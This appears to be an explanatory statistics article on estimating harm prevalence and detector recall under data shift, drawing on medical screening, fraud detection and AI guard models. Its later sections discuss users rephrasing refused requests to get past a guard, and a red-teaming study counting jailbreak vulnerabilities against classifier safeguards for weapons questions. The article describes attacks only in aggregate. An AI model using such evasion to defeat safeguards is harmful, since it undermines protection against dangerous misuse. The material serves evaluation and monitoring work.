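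| Round | Current guess | Corrected probability, high score | Corrected probability, low score | New guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 45% | 0.20% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 66% | 0.50% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 76% | 0.78% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 4.5% | 79% | 0.94% | 4.8% |
| Final | 5.0% | 81% | 1.05% | 5.0% |

When there are only two possible scores, the algorithm gives the same result as Rogan and Gladen's estimate, (4.95% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 5%. It can use more information from a full range of scores.

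Saerens and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural network trained on equal numbers of two artificial classes. When 10% of the new cases were positive, the algorithm estimated 14.7%, and the older method, which works like Rogan and Gladen's, estimated 18.1%. Correcting the scores with the algorithm's estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true prevalence. On three medical datasets with 20% positives, the estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%.

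Errors of this size matter little when a tenth of cases are positive. But if the true rate of harm were 0.1%, an estimate half a percentage point too high would be six times the true rate. The algorithm also depends on good calibration. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks, left a systematic gap between the average prediction and the true class shares.

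Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose an alternative that can work with weaker calibration. The method starts from the cases the model is most confident about and counts each case toward its most likely class. It did better than the 2002 algorithm on handwritten digits and small photographs. It may suit rare harm less well, because the most likely class for a doubtful exchange is nearly always "harmless".

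### When the positives themselves change

Suppose users learn to disguise their requests, so that the guard gives a high score to only 16% of harmful exchanges instead of 80%. The table shows the algorithm's estimate in this case and three others.

| What changed since training | True prevalence | High scores per 10,000 | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 179 | 1.0% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 495 | 5.0% |
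| Prevalence, and recall fell to 16% | 5% | 175 | 0.9% |
| False positive rate rose to 2% | 1% | 278 | 2.3% |

In the third row, harm has become five times as common, but the algorithm estimates that it has become slightly rarer. It gives low-scoring exchanges a 0.2% chance of being harmful, but 4.3% of them are harmful. Saerens and colleagues also offer a statistical test for whether prevalence has changed, but it would not help here because it checks whether a different prevalence would fit the scores better, and the old prevalence fits them almost perfectly.

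*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption a little. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and lets their shares change. That could help if weapons requests became more common relative to harassment, but not if a kind of harm appeared that was absent from the training data.

### From the clinic to the population

Diseases fit the label-shift assumption better than fraud or misuse do, because a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to screening. Even so, a test's recall can differ between a hospital and the general population, which doctors call spectrum bias or the spectrum effect.

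Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are a matter of degree and that tests make most of their mistakes near the cut-off. Hospitals see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. In their simulations, two populations had the same disease rate of 20%, but recall was 85% where many people were near the cut-off and 98% where the ill and the healthy formed well-separated groups.

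One example is a test for bacterial infection that has 97% recall and 97% specificity in a study of infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic. A family doctor who adjusts for a prevalence of 10% would conclude that a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. But in the general population the test has only 72% recall and 92% specificity, so the true chance is 50%.

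The numbers in that example are hypothetical, but the effect occurs in practice. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test and found that the study setting and the woman's age affected the test's recall or specificity. A guard model can have the same problem if its developers test it on blatant requests and then use it on traffic where most of the harm is borderline. The test would overstate the model's recall on that traffic, and adjusting for prevalence would not correct the error.

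### Fraudsters and late labels

Fraudsters adapt to the detector. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes the resulting concept drift as adversarial and says it occurs in the fraudulent class. It adds that until labels arrive, analysts can detect concept drift only if the mix of payments also changes. If thieves start buying the same train tickets as thousands of honest customers, that mix will look almost the same as before.

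According to *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), analysts mostly discover drift when the detector's error rate rises. The researchers tried to detect it earlier by measuring how Belgian card transactions changed between March and May 2015. Since nearly all payments are legitimate, this measure probably reflects changes in ordinary shopping more than changes in fraud.

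In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues study the delay before labels arrive, which they call verification latency. Investigators quickly label the transactions that trigger alerts, but most other labels come weeks later. The researchers therefore train one classifier on the quick labels and another on the slow ones, then combine their scores. They tested this method on more than 75 million online payments made over three years and report that it handled drift and delay effectively. But a new tactic that gets low scores will trigger few alerts, so it will appear mainly in the slow labels.

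Fraudsters can find out much sooner whether a tactic works. In the system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes, only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three more transactions within a day. The bank can also use those later payments. A detector that used the payments before and after a suspicious one did better than a detector that used only the earlier ones.

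### Users who can try again

Someone misusing a chatbot can rephrase a refused request in seconds, and each refusal gives a clue about what to change. Suppose a guard blocks 99% of harmful attempts. A user who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because one user may repeat a hopeless idea 100 times while another uses the refusals to find a wording that works, then reuses it for every later question.

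Recall per attempt can therefore be very different from recall per user. If ten users each fail 99 times and then succeed, the guard has blocked 99% of the attempts, but every user has still got through.

A few persistent users may also write most of the harmful exchanges. Suppose a test sample contains 1,000 harmful exchanges, 100 from each of ten users, and the guard's results on exchanges from the same user have a correlation of 0.5. The sample then estimates recall only about as precisely as 20 independent exchanges would. A single user can also shift prevalence. If a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones and one user wrote 400 of those, banning that user cuts prevalence from 0.1% to 0.06% without any improvement in the guard.

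### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Developers study adaptive misuse by paying people to attack their safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to find a method that would make a guarded model answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

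| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older type, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, which included the probe. The one vulnerability they found took 30 hours, and no method worked on all eight questions. This is the best result of the four, but it is based on one event. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers during the series.

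Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts doesn't show that the guard has 99.9995% recall, because a vulnerability is a method that its finder could use thousands of times or pass on to others. The number of attempts also depends on how persistently testers tried variations of ideas that had already failed. A method that extracted answers to five questions doesn't count as a vulnerability, though each answer would count as a miss in a measurement of recall.

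The testers also differ from real users. Many people who want something forbidden may ask for it directly, and the guard may catch nearly all of those requests. Others may be more capable than the testers. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find methods that worked on every question against the third system in the table.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes on stored attack attempts, and about 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best probe. That figure is closer to a miss rate, but because the attempts were stored, it doesn't reflect how attackers would adapt to a new guard.

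The red-team result is better understood as an estimate of the work needed to defeat the system. Finding one vulnerability in about 1,700 hours is compatible with an average of about 300 to tens of thousands of hours per vulnerability for people with these testers' skills. That helps a developer judge whom the guard will deter, but it doesn't show how much harm gets past the guard in ordinary use.

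### Watching for a change

Developers can monitor a guard's flag rate and average score without labels, and they will see a large jump within hours. But the guard that gave 175 high scores instead of 179 would have seemed stable while harm rose fivefold. To detect that kind of change, someone has to check which exchanges were actually harmful.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, propose a calibration CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum". It keeps a running total of the evidence that a model's probabilities have become wrong. To look for a doubling of the odds, the chart changes the total after each labelled case, where p is the predicted probability:

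harmful: add ln[2 ÷ (1 + p)]

harmless: subtract ln(1 + p)

The total never falls below zero, and the chart signals when the total passes a limit chosen to keep false alarms rare. In simulations with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chart signalled a doubling of the odds after 37 cases on average. The researchers also trained an image classifier to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any planes or birds. When planes and birds began to make up half of the images, the chart signalled within 33 images.

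The chart is much slower when positives are rare. At a predicted risk of 0.1%, a harmful exchange adds 0.69 to the total and a harmless one subtracts only 0.001. With a limit of 5, a false alarm would occur about once in 590,000 labelled exchanges, but the chart would need an average of about 11,000 exchanges to detect a doubling of harm. Reviewers who labelled 1,000 random exchanges a day would take about 11 days to detect it. If they wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 1,000 as harmful, the chart would signal a doubling that had not happened.

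A signal doesn't identify the cause, because label shift also multiplies all the odds by the same factor. Franck and colleagues advise finding out what has changed before recalibrating. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* recommends monitoring recall and specificity, which stay the same under pure label shift. At 0.1% prevalence, however, recall is undefined in 37% of random samples of 1,000 exchanges because they contain no harmful ones. Software that reports 0% or 100% in such cases creates meaningless jumps. The framework reports no value instead.

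Delayed labels provide another check, but analysts have to compare payments that have had the same amount of time to be reported. Suppose 1,000 frauds occur in a week. The bank learns at once about those it catches, and cardholders report a fifth of the others by the end of the week.

| True recall | Caught | Missed but already reported | Recall measured after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 40 | 95% |
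| 50% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

An analyst who compared the 83% with the 80% measured on older, fully reported payments would think the detector had improved slightly. Comparing it with the 95% measured on earlier weeks' payments when they were the same age would show the fall. The framework for delayed labels instead fills in missing labels with the model's own probabilities. This recovered recall on some real datasets but only partly corrected precision. If the model gave low scores to payments that used a new tactic, the framework would also count most of them as honest. Delayed labels help little with AI misuse, because much of it is never reported.

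Fresh random samples can reveal harm that nobody has reported or flagged, but only slowly. Suppose the guard's recall falls from 95% to 80%, and reviewers find 30 harmful exchanges in a random sample. If the guard missed at least five of them, that is good evidence of a fall, because a guard with 95% recall would miss that many less than 2% of the time. A guard with 80% recall would miss that many about three quarters of the time. At 0.1% prevalence, reviewers would have to label about 30,000 exchanges to find 30 harmful ones. That takes a month at 1,000 a day, far longer than the 30 hours needed by the tester who broke Anthropic's final system.
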